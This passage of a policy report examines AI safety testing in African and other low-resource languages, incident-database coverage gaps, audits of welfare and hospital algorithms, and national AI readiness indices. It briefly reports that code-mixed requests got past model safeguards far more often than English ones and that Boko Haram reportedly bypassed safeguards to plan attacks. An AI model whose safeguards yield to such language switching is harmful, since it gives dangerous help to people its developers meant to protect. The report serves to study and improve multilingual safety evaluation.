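| Translation | Best of the 14 | Among the weaker ones |
| National AI policy | Kenya had a draft; Tanzania and DR Congo had none | Senegal had one |
| Class | Fully ready | Emerging |

Swahili has 480 times as much text as Wolof, only partly because it has more speakers. It has between 23 and 34 bytes of text per speaker, compared with one byte per speaker for Wolof.

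The policy factor favours Wolof over Swahili, unless the researchers counted Rwanda's policy towards Swahili, which is an official language there. The factor made little difference either way, because 41 of the 57 African languages in FLORES-200 pass the policy test. A language may also get credit for a national policy that never mentions it.

Other placements depended on judgement. Models translated Yoruba about as poorly as Wolof, yet Yoruba was rated fully ready. The researchers attribute Yoruba's poor result to known errors in its part of FLORES-200, which is reasonable, but it means they overrode their main indicator. Oromo was rated mostly ready, although it and Wolof were among the lowest-scoring languages for sorting sentences. This was probably in part because Oromo has 37 million speakers.

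### A model has to understand the question first

Counting how often a model helps with harmful requests is a fair measure of safety only if the model understands them. As some of the Network's Telugu results showed, a model that replies with nonsense may get a good score without refusing anything. Roughly:

measured harm = share of requests understood × share of those answered harmfully

Suppose a model understands 99 percent of requests in English and 8 percent in Yoruba, and gives harmful answers to 20 percent of the English requests it understands and 50 percent of the Yoruba ones. Testers would record harmful answers to about 20 percent of all English requests (0.99 × 0.2) and 4 percent of all Yoruba requests (0.08 × 0.5). The model would look about five times safer in Yoruba, even though its safeguards are much worse in that language. If a new version understood 90 percent of Yoruba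 requests and its safeguards stayed the same, measured harm in Yoruba would rise to 45 percent.

The harm rates in this example are invented, but the comprehension rates are real. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and native speakers judged whether the answers showed understanding. Qwen3 32B's answers did so for 99 percent of the requests in English and 8 percent in Yoruba. The Yoruba rate was 92 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash but less than a third for each of three other models, including Aya 101, whose developers had deliberately trained it on Yoruba.

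Comprehension is hard to judge. GPT-4o Mini scored 72 percent for comprehension in Yoruba but only 50 percent in English, which is unlikely to reflect its real ability. It refused nearly half of the English requests, and raters may have struggled to tell from a short refusal whether the model had understood.

Yoruba is nevertheless classified as "fully ready". Its class reflects the language's resources and how well a few models handled it, so anyone testing a different model still has to check how well that model handles Yoruba. Azime and colleagues themselves found that GPT-4o often failed to answer in Sotho or switched to English, although Northern and Southern Sotho are in the top class.

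The UN Development Programme and South Korea's AI safety institute have set out what has to come before a safety test. Song, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, argue that testers still cannot examine most low-resource languages systematically, and that developers should build up to it in phases:

1. The model recognises the script and understands the text.
2. It follows instructions.
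3. It reasons about context.
4. It understands uncertainty.
5. Developers add full alignment (training the model to behave as people intend) and monitoring.

The order makes sense, since a test of refusals means little before the second phase. But Song and colleagues call for measurable thresholds without proposing any. One simple check would be to give the model harmless requests first. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, includes such requests, and models gave more off-target or incoherent answers to them in African languages than in English. If a model can't explain in Igbo how to register a charity, testers learn very little from its failure to explain how to run a fraud.

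The fourth phase looks distant even for models that pass the earlier ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested whether seven models were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the models were more confident in the right one 82 percent of the time in English and 60 percent in African languages, compared with 50 percent by chance. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers kept only English questions hard enough to lower English accuracy to the African level. But when they compared the languages on questions that were equally difficult in English, more than half of the gap remained. A nurse who relies on a chatbot to indicate when it is unsure is therefore worse off in Amharic than in English.

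Requiring a language to pass each phase before testing moves to the next is risky, because people already use chatbots in languages that would fail the first two. Testers can still learn from those languages if they record the failures separately. In *AfriGuard*, Azime and colleagues do this with a category called "incidental non-assistance", for answers that avoid harm only because they are incoherent, incomplete or in the wrong language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) likewise separates real refusals from failures to produce a usable answer. It also shows that models sometimes gave harmful answers to requests they had failed to understand in a separate check, so the formula above is too simple.

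### Translated tests and local harms

Even where models are competent enough to test, the tests may cover the wrong harms. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that researchers still make most safety datasets by translating existing ones. Translation distorts some requests, as it did in the Network's Malay prompts, and it can only carry over harms that the original writers thought of. An American team is unlikely to ask about a toxic product sold at markets in Kano, but one of the reviewed studies found that a model described toxic local products as safe in Hausa.

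Translation still seems good enough for testing harms that are much the same everywhere, but poor at finding new ones. One study in the review found that, for most low-resource languages, translating text into English before checking it for abuse worked better than checking it directly. Another matched the results of 200,000 translated Hindi examples with 40,000 carefully filtered ones. Okolo suggests building tests from regional material instead of translations, such as the West African school-leaving exam, which would also be a decent check of competence.

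*AfriGuard* uses ten categories of harm, which Azime and colleagues drew partly from African work on AI policy. Models did worst at recognising "ethical and moral risk", which includes manipulation that breaks no law. The only source listed for this category was a paper on an African agenda for AI safety. Language was not the main obstacle. Sunflower, a model adapted for African languages, scored 58 percent at sorting requests into the ten categories in English and 55 percent in the African languages. A test that used only the usual categories would have missed the weakness on ethical and moral risk in both English and the African languages.

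The team also used an AI model to write scenarios for each country and asked native speakers to check them. The Wolof reviewers judged about 15 percent of their scenarios implausible, compared with roughly 1 percent or less for every other language. These reviewers may have been stricter, or the model may have been less accurate about Senegal.

The review found that training a model on more text in a language can weaken its existing safeguards, even if the text is harmless. This is the review's most awkward finding for the phased approach, because developers commonly use such training to make a model better at a language. A developer who gets a model over the competence threshold in Wolof may therefore make it less safe at the same time.

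Training a model on safety examples can make it safer or less safe, depending on the format of the examples. *AfriGuard* trained a small model that others had already adapted for African languages. With plain pairs of requests and answers, the model's safety score in those languages rose from 50.5 to 73.9 out of 100. When the training also had it label each request as safe or unsafe, the score fell to 38.5. Anyone who adapts a model like this needs to test it again afterwards.

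For their review, Lemofouet and colleagues searched for studies in English in three large databases, so they probably missed work in French, Portuguese or Arabic and work published in local journals. They also used an AI model to cut 242 candidates to 70, though they report checking the rejected papers and finding none useful. Few safety benchmarks exist for African languages, so much of the evidence comes from Asia, and findings about Hindi or Singlish may not hold for Hausa.

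### Does safety carry over from English?

Safety training does not carry over fully from English, which is a reason to make language a central part of safety assessments rather than an incidental note. Safeguards can be weaker in some other languages, so an assessor who tests only in English can get a different result from one who tests in those languages too.

Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, argue for safety work in the languages of the Global South, including everyday speech that mixes two languages. In one study they describe, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 9 percent in English to about 69 percent in mixed language. A correction to the models recovered around 80 percent of the lost safety, which implies a rate of about 21 percent (69 − 0.8 × 60), still more than double the rate in English.

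They also found that when developers corrected a fact in English, the correction often did not carry over to answers in Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. If a company corrects a dangerous error about a medicine in English, users in Chennai who ask in Tamil may still get the old answer.

The paper briefly summarizes four earlier studies by overlapping teams, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Its best evidence on language mixing also comes more from Hindi and Arabic than from sub-Saharan languages. But many people in Nairobi and Lagos mix languages all day, and the readiness classes can't describe how they speak, because the classes rank single languages such as Swahili and have no place for a sentence that is half Swahili and half English.

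Some of what models learn in English evidently carries over to other languages, so "safety does not carry over" is too strong as a general rule. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) studied 23 languages and found that models can internally represent a request as harmful and still fail at the later step of refusing it. This finding is fairly hopeful, because developers may not have to teach every idea of harm again in every language.

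The results for newer models in *AfriGuard* also vary too much to support a general rule. The researchers gave each model the same requests in ten African languages and in English, and an AI judge scored how well each answer handled the risk.

| Model | English | African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 19.0 |
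| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 42.0 |

The scores in the middle two rows are the best argument for testing in more languages. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4 31B score almost the same in English, so a ministry that saw only those scores could reasonably choose either, but in African languages they are 14 points apart. Language is structural here by the deletion test, because removing the African-language results would hide the main difference between the two models, even though safety carries over quite well in one of them.

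The top row calls for some caution because the judge was also an OpenAI model and may have favoured a model from the same company. Human reviewers agreed with at least 87 percent of the judge's labels in each of the three languages they checked, which is reassuring, but they did not check the other seven languages.

### Are better models closing the gap?

The gap in safety is now small for the best commercial models. The readiness report relies on models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so its benchmark results are dated. *AfriSUD* (2026) tested how well models label words as nouns, verbs and so on in nine African languages. GPT-4o averaged 72 percent without examples, GPT-5.2 76 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro even did slightly better in Wolof than in Swahili, although labelling grammar is a much narrower skill than handling a conversation about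 someone's health.

Language quality is improving more slowly. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 99 in *AfriGuard* for the quality of its English and 86 for its African languages, a far larger gap than in safety. *Nsanku* (2026) tested 19 models on translation for Ghanaian languages and found none that was both good and consistent. The best model scored about twice as high as the median, so users' experience depends heavily on which model they can get.

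People with the fewest resources often need small models. Qwen3.5 4B is recent, and a hospital could run it cheaply on its own machines, but it has one of the widest gaps in the test. Models adapted for African languages did better, though still far worse than GPT-5.6 Luna. Cost is a drawback of commercial models, as Song and colleagues say that AI can cost up to five times as much to use in a low-resource language as in English. Improvements in the best models will therefore help well-funded users, such as a bank in Lagos, sooner than a clinic in rural Senegal.

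### Who gains from a ranking

Azime and colleagues want their classes to guide investment, but funders with different goals could use them to make opposite choices. Funders who want a useful safety benchmark soon should choose the fully ready languages, because models are more likely to understand the test, while those who want to help neglected languages should start with the least ready ones.

There are good reasons for the first approach. A benchmark in Hausa could protect 77 million speakers, compared with 5 million for one in Wolof, and a test protects nobody if models can't process it. But the approach also tends to reinforce existing gaps. A language with no benchmark goes into the bottom class, a funder looking for quick results passes it over, and it still has no benchmark when someone next updates the ranking. The researchers' ranking reflects which languages other people chose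 to include in FLORES-200.

*AfriGuard* suggests that the classes need not work this way. Seven of its ten languages are fully ready, but it also includes Oromo and Twi from the second class and Wolof from the third. It has nearly 1,000 test requests in Wolof, about as many as in Swahili. For each language, the team needed three native speakers to check the material and a coordinator to supervise them, a modest requirement compared with training a model. The Lacuna Fund and Google.org funded the work.

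However, none of the ten languages comes from the bottom class, and the team chose them partly according to where it could find qualified reviewers. Choosing this way is hard to avoid, but it favours languages that universities already teach and researchers already study.

A separate budget for languages in the lower classes would reduce the problem, because Wolof projects would not have to compete with Swahili projects for the same grant. Funders could pay for safety tests in the top class and for text, basic benchmarks and reviewer training in the others. Publishing the weights used to rank the languages would also help, because Senegalese researchers could then see whether more text, better translation or something else would move Wolof up.

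## Incident records and audits: which harms become evidence

Safety tests in Swahili or Wolof show what a model might do, but not what AI has already done to people in Kenya or Senegal. Evidence of actual harm comes mostly from incident databases, which collect reports of AI going wrong, and from audits, in which outsiders examine a system that an organisation uses or is about to use. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel review only published work, so their assessments will omit any harm missing from the published record.

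### How a harm drops out

Suppose a lending app in Lilongwe wrongly rejects a market trader's loan application because its model misreads her phone records. Before an assessment can cover her case, she has to find out that AI made the decision, a journalist has to write about it, an editor at an incident database has to find the article, a researcher has to use the entry in a study, and an assessor has to cite the study.

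Fairly small differences at each step between a harm and its entry in an incident database multiply. In an example with invented numbers, AI harms 1,000 people in each of two countries. In country A, half of them learn that AI was involved, the press reports a fifth of those cases, and database editors add half of the reported ones. In country B, the shares are a fifth, a tenth and a fifth. The database ends up with 50 cases from country A and 4 from country B.

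- Country A: 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 50 entries
- Country B: 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 4 entries

Country B is at most 2.5 times worse than Country A at any one step, but someone who counted entries would conclude that AI does 12.5 times as much harm in Country A.

Research on disasters gives some idea of how much press coverage may affect which harms are recorded. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites a 2007 finding that a disaster in Africa must kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in American media. Malawian newspapers would cover a flood in Malawi, but database editors may never see their articles. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database, one of the oldest collections, draws almost entirely on English-language media and includes only a very small fraction of the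 incidents covered in the press.

Researchers then exclude more cases, or don't record where they happened. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases but did not record the country of any incident. The paper warns readers not to treat its figures as global, but this warning is incidental by the deletion test. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator. A small Malawian lender files nothing with that regulator, so its mistakes could not have entered the study even if a database had recorded them.

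Official reporting could document AI incidents without relying on the press, but it is rare. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) found that by May 2026 only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents, and New York's takes effect in 2027. No low- or middle-income country had such a law. The European and Californian rules don't require authorities to publish the reports, so outside researchers may learn little from them.

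### What the databases contain

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two databases as they stood in May 2024. The United States accounted for 424 of the 905 entries in one of them, the AIAAIC Repository, which lists AI incidents and controversies. Britain had 59 and China 53, bringing the three countries' share to about 60 percent. India, which has more people than any of them, had 21. China belongs to the Global South on both definitions used here, so the imbalance is not simply between rich and poor countries.

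The AI Incident Database did not record countries in a comparable way, but it drew on a narrow range of sources. The eight outlets that supplied the most reports, led by *The Guardian*, *The Verge* and *The New York Times*, were all American or British. Four named people submitted about half of its incidents. Agarwal and Nene want the International Telecommunication Union to lead work on a common reporting standard that gives priority to developing countries.

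*Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) found that African countries averaged about 1.3 percent of the incidents in the OECD's monitor and 4.2 percent of those in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. The OECD monitor now holds about 18,935 incidents and hazards, so 1.3 percent would be roughly 250. The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1618 by the end of July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), so its African total would be near 70.

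Africa's share of AI incidents need not match its share of the world's population, which is nearly a fifth. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count mixes how much people use AI, how often it harms them and how often anyone reports the harm. If Africans used AI a third as much as the world average and it harmed them at the same rate per use, they would suffer about 6 percent of incidents. The AI Incident Database would then be fairly accurate, while the OECD's monitor would be recording only about a fifth of the African incidents it should, relative to other regions. The one-third figure is a guess, and without better data on use nobody can say how much of the gap comes from poor reporting.

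The difference between the two databases suggests that where people look affects which incidents they find. The OECD draws on a commercial news feed, whereas editors at the AI Incident Database also search African news and fact-checking sites. In a roundup for the AI Incident Database (2026), an editor described similar searches of Balkan sources for incidents the database had missed. The two databases also define incidents differently, so search effort may not explain the whole difference.

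Most of the African entries concern deepfakes, scams and fraud. Iradukunda suggests this is because they are easier to discover. A fact-checker can spot a fake video of a president, but nobody sees a list of the people a lending app wrongly rejected.

Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid these problems by comparing trends in harm and use. If recorded harm doubles while use triples, harm per use has fallen by a third. This holds even if the database includes only a small share of cases, as long as that share stays the same. The method is sensible for American chatbot users, their main example. It works less well for Africa, where a new search of local newspapers could double the count in a month with no change in actual harm.

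Their other suggestion, which may be more useful to poor countries, is that analysts call a harm "unclassifiable" when experts cannot agree on a range or the range spans more than a factor of 100. If an assessment listed lending errors in Malawi as unclassifiable instead of omitting them, funders would at least know what to study.

Leaving out African incidents also weakens assessments that cover only frontier AI. Iradukunda cites a July 2026 report that the terrorist group Boko Haram had bypassed the safeguards of several leading models and used them to plan attacks. The same models are sold almost everywhere, so people in London could exploit the same weaknesses that criminals find in the Lake Chad Basin.

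### What the press covers in each region

The databases depend on what journalists write about. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) started with 1.2 million English-language articles on AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only those from national news outlets whose political leaning they could rate, then dropped articles with paywalls or broken links, which left 42,853 articles from 27 countries. GPT-4o found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of them and sorted these effects into categories the researchers had developed by labelling 1,060 examples by hand.

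The table shows the share of those 16,312 articles that mention each kind of risk. One article can mention several.

| Risk | All regions | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% | Africa, 55.6% | Middle East, 43.0% |
| Legal and rights (privacy, bias, copyright) | 32.9% | Oceania, 38.3% | Asia, 29.5% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% | Oceania, 16.4% | Middle East, 11.6% |
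| Content safety (abuse material, hate speech) | 8.3% | Middle East, 15.6% | Asia, 6.2% |
| Existential | 7.2% | Europe and Middle East, 9.0% | Africa |

Environmental risks appeared in only 1.9 percent of articles. An assessor who relied on the press would therefore learn little about the electronic waste and water use that worry the African Union.

The regions are surprisingly similar, and the smaller differences are probably not meaningful, because GPT-4o put about 15 percent of the hand-labelled examples in a plainly wrong category. The researchers also dropped six of their 12 categories, including concentration of power, because the model recognised them too poorly. That omission is unfortunate, since who controls AI is one of the main concerns of developing countries.

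The sample also limits what we can learn about the Global South, because it has no articles from Latin America and none in French, Arabic, Swahili or Hindi. The study sorts articles by the country of the outlet, so if a Nairobi newspaper reprints a story about layoffs in California, the story counts as African coverage of societal risk. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the technology industry and shared ideas of what is newsworthy may make English-language coverage more uniform. The study therefore shows what people in these regions can read about AI in English, which is weak evidence of how AI has affected them.

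### Audits of systems that governments already use

An auditor can find harms that the victims don't know about. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in ten years. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, 60 percent of them designed in the past four years.

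The exact count is debatable because the paper also describes 13 light assessments by Eticas, the auditing organisation that published it, and more than a dozen by a Chilean university laboratory. Together, these would exceed 20 if each counted separately. Under a strict definition of an audit, however, the paper identifies none published in full in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

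The most striking case is a welfare system that scores 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country. Officials described each score as the child's risk of harm, but the model predicted whether the state would separate the child from their family. The developers chose that outcome because it was the easiest to predict.

They advertised a score of 0.94 for how well the model ranked children by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This sounds excellent, but separation is rare, affecting about three children in 1,000. At the level where the system raised an alert, it caught 73 percent of the children whom the state later separated. The system suggested alerts for the 5 percent of children with the highest scores, so for every 100,000 children:

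- the state separates 300 from their families
- the system flags 5,000
- the flagged group includes 219 of the 300 (0.73 × 300) and misses the other 81

So only about one flagged child in 23 was later separated. Some of the others surely needed help too, but a caseworker who read "0.94" as 94 percent accuracy would be badly misled. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left them out of the training data. Eticas delivered the audit in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it, so no assessor could have cited it until Galdon Clavell and Magaard described it six years later.

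Eticas published an audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to deteriorate and had processed 8.6 million visits by 2021. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were correct for 68 percent of the men but only 39 percent of the women. It was also more likely to miss young women in danger than young men. The audit used 2,874 records from a single hospital, so results at other hospitals may differ.

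The evidence on credit and education is much thinner. Galdon Clavell and Magaard name both among the areas that escape scrutiny, but they describe no audit of a system that decides who gets a loan or a school place. They may well be right, since their complaint is that audits are lacking, but this part of their argument is still a plausible guess.

The comparison with rich countries is also weaker than it looks. The paper cites 524 British firms that sell AI assurance, meaning services that check whether AI is trustworthy, but gives no figure for how many British public systems have a published audit. When New York City required audits of hiring software, fewer than 5 percent of covered employers published one. Galdon Clavell also heads an international association of algorithmic auditors, and Eticas sells audits, so both stand to gain if funders demand more audits.

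### Is the gap outside every mandate?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that this gap lies outside the mandate of every institution created in the recent wave of AI governance, not just the national safety institutes. They cite the International AI Safety Report as evidence, mistakenly calling it the Network's first report. The British government commissioned the Report, so its scope is not evidence of what the Network may do.

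The word "every" is harder to defend. The UN panel is an exception that the paper never discusses. Its remit covers the risks, opportunities and impacts of all non-military AI, which clearly includes a welfare algorithm in Chile or a hospital system in Brazil, and it could publish a thematic brief on such systems at any time. Kenya's safety institute is another exception. According to Adan and colleagues, it has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate to assess AI systems in use in African contexts, although there is no public record of it having its own computing power.

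The UN panel may only review existing research, which limits what it can report about harms from welfare algorithms. A brief on the subject would rest on a handful of Latin American and Indian studies, with almost no research for most of Africa. The panel's July list of evidence gaps included AI's effects on society but not the shortage of audits, so the panel has not yet asked anyone to fill that gap.

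### Who could do the missing work

Dias wrote the 2026 brief *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. The brief draws on interviews with 20 people who work on AI assurance in Africa, Latin America and East and Southeast Asia. Many of them named the shortage of computing power as a major obstacle. Testing 30 models on one broad benchmark cost $38,001 in fees for the commercial models and took an estimated 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. India and Brazil initially set aside about $2 million and $7 million for AI trust and safety, compared with $36.5 million for Canada's safety institute and $82 million for the American one.

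Other obstacles are cultural, legal and commercial. A standard test for bias covers race, religion and disability but not caste, so Indian testers had to rewrite it. A Kenyan research organisation uses expensive encryption methods to satisfy data protection laws, although Dias thinks removing names from the data could protect people just as well for far less money. One interviewee said that in the Global South, it is mainly companies with foreign clients that pay for assurance, because of foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. If so, exported products are more likely to be checked than domestic welfare systems.

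Dias wants governments to begin with a national assessment of AI risks, then choose methods, build skills, set criteria and cooperate with other countries. Many public agencies can't do the testing themselves, so they should support and oversee private firms, universities and civil society groups that can. Where testing is too difficult, Dias suggests checking an organisation's procedures first. Checking procedures is cheaper, but it might not have revealed how many children the welfare system missed.

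Galdon Clavell and Magaard instead think auditors are scarce because nobody has to hire them, and that skills would follow if someone paid. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million spent each year on AI for development, and they know of none that requires an independent evaluation as a condition of funding. All of their own audits and assessments happened because a funder chose to pay. Paying for audits seems like the right place to start, although money can't produce an experienced auditor in Lilongwe within a year. Dias thanks Galdon Clavell for contributing, so the two papers are not fully independent.

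Adan and colleagues also ask who controls an evaluation, on what terms the evaluators get access to models and computers, whether these are adequate for the purpose, and whether the evaluators can choose their subject, publish and continue without anyone's permission. They applied this framework to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Do Africans design the evaluation? | Do they control computing, data and money? | Projects |
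|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | No, or partly | No | 4 |
| Dependent innovation | Yes | No | 5 |
| Constrained independence | Yes | Yes, or partly | 3 |

Only two of the 12 teams were highly independent: Sunbird AI in Uganda, which tested speech recognition with a foundation's grant, and a South African group that studied how models judge sentiment in African languages. Teams that designed a test but relied on someone else's computers were at most partially independent. Adan and colleagues admit that this follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

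The cases also suggest that computing power matters less than Dias's interviewees feared, at least for small studies. Sunbird needed about 20 hours of processor time for one study. A team in Barcelona used one consumer graphics card to test an AI system on pregnancy scans from hospitals in five African countries. African clinicians collected the images but did not design the study or analyse the results.

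None of the 12 projects audited a government's welfare or credit system, where the ministry's data is usually the hardest thing to get. But the framework fits the child-welfare audit well. Eticas had the skills, money and broad access to the data, but the audit still failed as public evidence because someone else decided whether to publish it. Adan and colleagues recommend multi-year funding, direct access to models and the right to publish separately. For audits of public systems, the right to publish is probably the most urgent of these, and funders could write it into a contract before anyone knows the findings.

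### Is this a job for ordinary regulators?

One reply is that none of this belongs in an international safety assessment. A welfare algorithm affects one country's citizens under that country's laws, and its courts and regulators can order changes, which an international panel cannot. Domestic oversight sometimes works. In 2022 a court in Buenos Aires ordered experts to examine the city's facial recognition system. They found officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives it was meant for, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) likewise argues that India, which has no general AI law or clear plan for one, would do best to strengthen its existing rules for each sector.

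The reply is right that national regulators should do the audits. A regulator in Santiago knows Chilean law and can demand data, and a team of frontier AI researchers would add little. But this is a less convincing reason for international assessors to ignore the results. The World Health Organization estimates road deaths in every country without enforcing traffic law, which is national. The UN panel could similarly report which countries publish audits, what the auditors found and where there are no audits. Leaving these systems out is easier to defend for the International AI Safety Report, which has a narrower scope.

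Ordinary regulation also depends on a regulator being able to reach whoever is responsible. The child-welfare model came partly from an academic centre on another continent, and an international institution paid for the system. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but gave up because it could not get access. Dias adds that a poor country that depends on foreign aid may hesitate to impose rules on American companies after the EU's AI Act drew threats of tariffs.

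Public systems are also getting harder to separate from frontier AI. Eticas assessed a platform that gives farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, using a language model that answers from documents supplied by several organisations. If the model misunderstands Swahili, Kenyan regulators might notice bad advice about maize and Tanzanian regulators bad advice about medicines, without either knowing that the problems had the same cause. An international assessor could make that connection, but only if both regulators had published their findings.

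## Whether states are ready to assess and govern AI

A Kenyan regulator can publish a farming chatbot's faults only if it has staff who can test the chatbot and a law that requires the developer to answer questions. Many governments have neither. The Next Web (2026) reported the UN panel's warning that poorer nations may be unable to "build, inspect, or audit" the systems they depend on. India's technology minister referred to this capacity as "institutional readiness" in the International AI Safety Report, and several organisations now try to measure it country by country.

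The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) notes that some AI readiness indices emphasise innovation and investment, while others look at ethics, governance or skills. A government can be ready to profit from AI long before it is ready to assess or govern it, so a high rank means little unless readers know which kind of readiness the index measures.

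### What three measures count

Of the three, UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology focuses least on comparing countries, and it does not rank them. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists it among the tools that accompany UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Its questions cover law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. Once a government agrees to take part, a national team gathers the answers with UNESCO's help, and the resulting report makes recommendations for that country. The report can help a poor country's government decide what to fix first, but it is less useful for comparing Malawi with Zambia. The government also helps to assess itself, so it has an obvious interest in the result.

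The Global Index on Responsible AI ranks countries. A South African think tank produces it and published the second edition in July 2026. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the researchers turned commitments in UNESCO's Recommendation and the OECD's AI principles into indicators. The indicators fall under three pillars (AI policy, civil society engagement and enabling conditions) and five subjects: public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion, labour and skills, and trust and safety. The evidence dates from November 2023 to September 2025.

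The index covers 135 countries, 39 of them in Africa. The average score is about 35 out of 100 worldwide, 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South. These averages imply that roughly 70 percent of the countries are in the Global South as the researchers define it. They hired one local expert in each country to collect the evidence. Local experts will find documents that someone searching from abroad would miss, but 135 people will also apply the same instructions somewhat differently. Much of the money came from Canadian and British public funds.

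The second edition also checks whether policies are carried out, which is more useful than only counting them. It found evidence of implementation for 55 percent of active frameworks worldwide and 45 percent in the Global South.

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) comes from a team in Beijing under Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It scores 40 countries on six pillars:

- **Environment:** cybersecurity and the number of recorded AI incidents
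- **Institutions:** whether the country has a national AI safety institute or something similar
- **Instruments:** laws, policies and technical frameworks on AI safety
- **Research:** publications and patents on AI safety
- **Participation:** which international statements and meetings the country's government, companies and researchers joined
- **Existential safety:** plans for AI that threatens humanity's survival

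The team took its data from international databases and public documents. It covered few poorer countries. Twelve of the 40 countries, including China, are middle-income on the World Bank's list for the year to June 2026. Eleven of these are upper-middle-income and one, India, is lower-middle-income. None of the 40 is low-income.

| Measure | What it counts | Countries | Who supplies the data |
|---|---|---|---|
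| UNESCO's methodology | Law, society, education, economy, infrastructure | Those that take part | A national team, with UNESCO |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Policies and their implementation, civil society, enabling conditions | 135, including 39 in Africa | One local expert per country |
| Global Index for AI Safety | Incidents, institutes, laws, research, diplomacy, plans for existential risk | 40, including one in Africa | A team in Beijing, from public sources |

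Some of the Beijing team's choices favour countries that already lead in AI, most clearly in the last pillar. The team found no government with a plan for existential risk, so the only points available came from an outside group's grades for six AI companies, based in the United States, Britain and China. The best grade was a D+. A country whose companies plan badly for catastrophe could therefore outscore one with no graded companies.

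The institutions pillar may give Argentina too much credit. The country ranks 13th overall, just above Italy and India, although it joined none of the ten international activities on the team's list. The team counts Argentina's "Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security" as a national AI safety institution, but the source is a government notice about new tools for fighting cybercrime. The unit therefore appears to use AI for policing and may never test whether an AI system is safe.

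The participation pillar includes five items for governments, and six governments have all five: the United States, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Four of the items are declarations, two on AI safety from the Bletchley and Seoul summits and two on military AI. The fifth is the Network's first meeting, which was mainly for its ten members. Counting only the declarations adds Germany and the Netherlands, for a total of eight.

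The index does not include Kenya, which would have done fairly well on these five items. Kenya attended the Network meeting and endorsed one of the military declarations, which already gives it more of the items than 19 of the 40 governments have.

### South Africa on two scales

South Africa, the only African country in the Beijing index, ranks 24th with 24.9 points, four places above Norway. The Global Index on Responsible AI ranks Norway first of 135 countries, while South Africa is not among the six African countries that score above the world average.

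| Country | Global Index for AI Safety (2025) | Global Index on Responsible AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.0 (1st) | 53.3 |
| China | 72.7 (3rd) | 43.6 |
| Singapore | 65.1 (6th) | 45.2 |
| Brazil | 26.0 (20th) | 63.3 (11th) |
| South Africa | 24.9 (24th) | Below about 35 |
| Norway | 22.8 (28th) | 74.7 (1st) |
| Nigeria | Not covered | 45.9 (38th) |
| Kenya | Not covered | 39.5 |

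We can learn very little from South Africa's 2.1-point lead over Norway in the first index. The two countries have the same participation record. Neither government joined any of the five items, and each gets a single tick for a 2023 statement on AI risk. Neither country has a safety institute on the team's list or a graded company, so the gap must come from cybersecurity, recorded incidents, laws or research.

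Recorded incidents are a poor guide to safety here. The team took them from the OECD's monitor, which holds few African cases, and gave lower scores to countries with more exposed safety problems. Sparse press coverage can therefore make a country look safer. It is unclear how much this raised South Africa's score, but the bias would favor almost any African country that joined the index.

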